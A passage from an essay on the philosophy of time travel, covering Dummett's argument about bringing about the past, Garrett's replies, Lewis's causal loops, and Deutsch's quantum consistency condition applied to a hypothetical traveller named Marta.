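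In his contribution to the special issue, Price discusses the older objection that time travel requires unlikely coincidences. He now accepts that this begs the question, because the coincidences aren't unlikely if time travel occurs. But he compares relying on them to defending Aristotle's physics by supposing that every experiment against it will go wrong by accident. He argues that such a defence is consistent but leaves the theory highly implausible. Marta's heart attack is a problem only if machines like hers are possible.

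### Whether to find out first

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett considers attempts to affect the past without time travel. A father hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and prays that his son was among them. Some theologians object that he is asking God to change the past, which is impossible. Dummett answers that the father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning now. A God who knows the future could have saved the son because of the prayer to come. The driver in the desert likewise acted on her knowledge of what the hitchhiker would do later.

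A sceptic may reply that the son has either drowned or survived, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett points out that Londoners used the same argument during the bombing, reasoning that a bomb would either kill them or not, so there was no point in going to a shelter. The argument is bad because a person may survive *as a result of* going to the shelter. Anyone who thinks it works for the past but not for the future has to find a relevant difference between them.

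Dummett considers a chief whose young men go away to hunt lions. The chief dances to make them brave, and keeps dancing after the hunt is over but before anyone has reported on it. Someone challenges him to dance after he has heard a report that the men were cowards. If he dances and the report is true, dancing doesn't guarantee bravery. If he finds that he can't dance, dancing isn't fully under his control. If the reports are always false when he dances, he can no longer trust them. Dummett concludes that someone who thinks an act makes a past event more probable must give up the idea that they can find out, independently of what they intend to do, whether the event happened.

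Marta plans to travel back and bury the books under a certain boundary stone, so she could dig there before she leaves. Suppose she would stay at home if she found nothing, to save herself the trip. Then two histories are consistent. In one, she finds the books, goes back and buries them. In the other, she finds nothing and stays at home, which may be the only reason the books aren't there. If she would go whatever she found, an empty hole would mean that the plan had failed or that someone had since moved the books. What she can learn by digging therefore depends on what she would do afterwards.

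Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past makes as much sense as bringing about the future, but denies that the agent's knowledge has to be limited. If Marta finds the books along with a dated note in her own handwriting, she knows they survived and that she will go. She can still go to save them, much as someone who knows they will keep an appointment can still have a reason to keep it. Garrett (2020), in *Michael Dummett, Reasons to Act, and Bringing About the Past*, identifies two arguments that trying to affect the past can never be rational, and accepts Dummett's reply to only one.

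### What a single timeline does to the argument

The dependence claim needs the most care on a single timeline. One version of it was that Dana's complete state of mind screens off her history from her decision. Suppose Marta's complete state of mind at noon leaves an even chance that she will go to 1500. An observer who also knows that her note has been under the stone since 1500 can be certain that she will go, so her state of mind doesn't screen off her whole history. It still screens off the decision's earlier causes, but her history now includes some of the decision's effects. The dependence claim holds only as a claim about what influences her. The note can't influence Marta until she has read it or heard of it, and from then on it does so through her present state.

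That state may come from the decision. In one of Lewis's examples, a traveller learns how to build a time machine from his older self, who learned it in the same conversation when he was younger. Marta might get a map of the hiding place from an older Marta, bury the books where the map shows, and later give the map to her younger self. Each of her choices would have a cause, but nobody would ever have picked the place. Lewis considers such loops strange but possible, and compares them to the Big Bang, which many people also think has no explanation.

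The equivalence claim still holds if a time traveller can act on the past. The proof that Dana has an indifferent double relies only on the rule for multiplying probabilities and the fact that the description of the future includes her act. Both remain true if the act has effects in 1500. Marta's double, which cares about nothing before 2026, would step into the machine because it values futures in which someone with these memories carries a spade into a machine. If "future" means what comes later in Marta's personal time, the double is less odd, because the rescue of the books is in her future, just as tomorrow is.

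The best argument for the idleness claim does not apply here, because Marta's acts affect the past. A concern for history made no difference to a choice when the value of the past was simply added to the value of the future and no act affected the past or gave evidence about it. Even if Marta values the books' survival in 1500 separately from everything later, that value favours going over staying. The causal and evidential theories agree about this, whereas only the evidential theory gave weight to Alice's wish about P.

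### A bit that returns inverted

Some machines do not seem to fit on a single timeline. Suppose a device receives a bit from its own future, inverts it and sends it back to the moment it arrived. If a 0 arrives, the device sends back a 1, so a 1 should have arrived. A 1 leads to the same kind of contradiction. No definite value is consistent, so a defender of the single timeline has to say that the device will break down or that nobody will manage to build it.

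In *Quantum Mechanics near Closed Timelike Lines* (1991), the physicist David Deutsch requires consistency of the bit's quantum state instead of its value. For this device, the condition reduces to one about probabilities. If the bit arrives as a 1 with probability *p*, it leaves as a 1 with probability 1 − p. These must be equal because the bit that leaves is the bit that arrives, so

p = 1 − p, and therefore p = 1/2

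Deutsch proved that his condition always has at least one solution. He explains it through the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world has many branches. A 0 arrives in half the branches and a 1 in the other half, and a bit that leaves one kind of branch arrives in the other kind.

In this model, an agent chooses among rules that produce different proportions. Suppose the library burns if no traveller arrives, while a traveller who arrives saves it with probability 0.9. Let *t* be the share of branches in which Marta arrives. If she goes back only when the records show a fire, she leaves from the branches where nobody arrived and from a tenth of the others. The share she leaves from must equal the share she arrives in:

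t = (1 − t) + 0.1t

This gives t = 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

| When Marta goes back | Branches she arrives in | Branches where the library survives |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the records show that it burned | 53% | 47% |
| Whatever the records show | 100% | 90% |
| Only if the records show that a traveller saved it | 0% | 0% |

Under the best of these rules, Marta should go back even when she has read that a traveller saved the library. By then the library in her own branch is safe, and staying at home can't endanger it, so she is in much the same position as the hitchhiker once he has reached town. Unlike him, she can still do some good by going, because she will arrive in another branch and may save the library there. Whether she has a reason to go depends on whether she cares about other branches.

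Lewis also considers a simpler branching story, without Deutsch's condition on probabilities. Tim travels back from a branch in which his grandfather survived. A second branch splits off when Tim arrives, and he kills his grandfather there. Lewis accepts that this story is consistent but denies that Tim changes the past, because the grandfather still survives in the first branch.

Branching restores much of the sceptic's argument. The containment claim holds in personal time, although a visit is now a poor way for a traveller to check her own history, because once she arrives she sees the history of another branch. As the dependence claim suggests, her state of mind again screens off her whole history from her decision, because the decision affects other branches and not the history that led to it. The equivalence claim still holds. The idleness claim still fails for a debt or a promise,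 which can affect what an agent should do next in any world. But a wish that one's own past had been different cancels again on the causal theory, because no trip can affect that past. Dana could travel to a branch and stop another Dana from taking the $100, so that the neighbour there keeps the money, but she would still have stolen the $100 in her own past.
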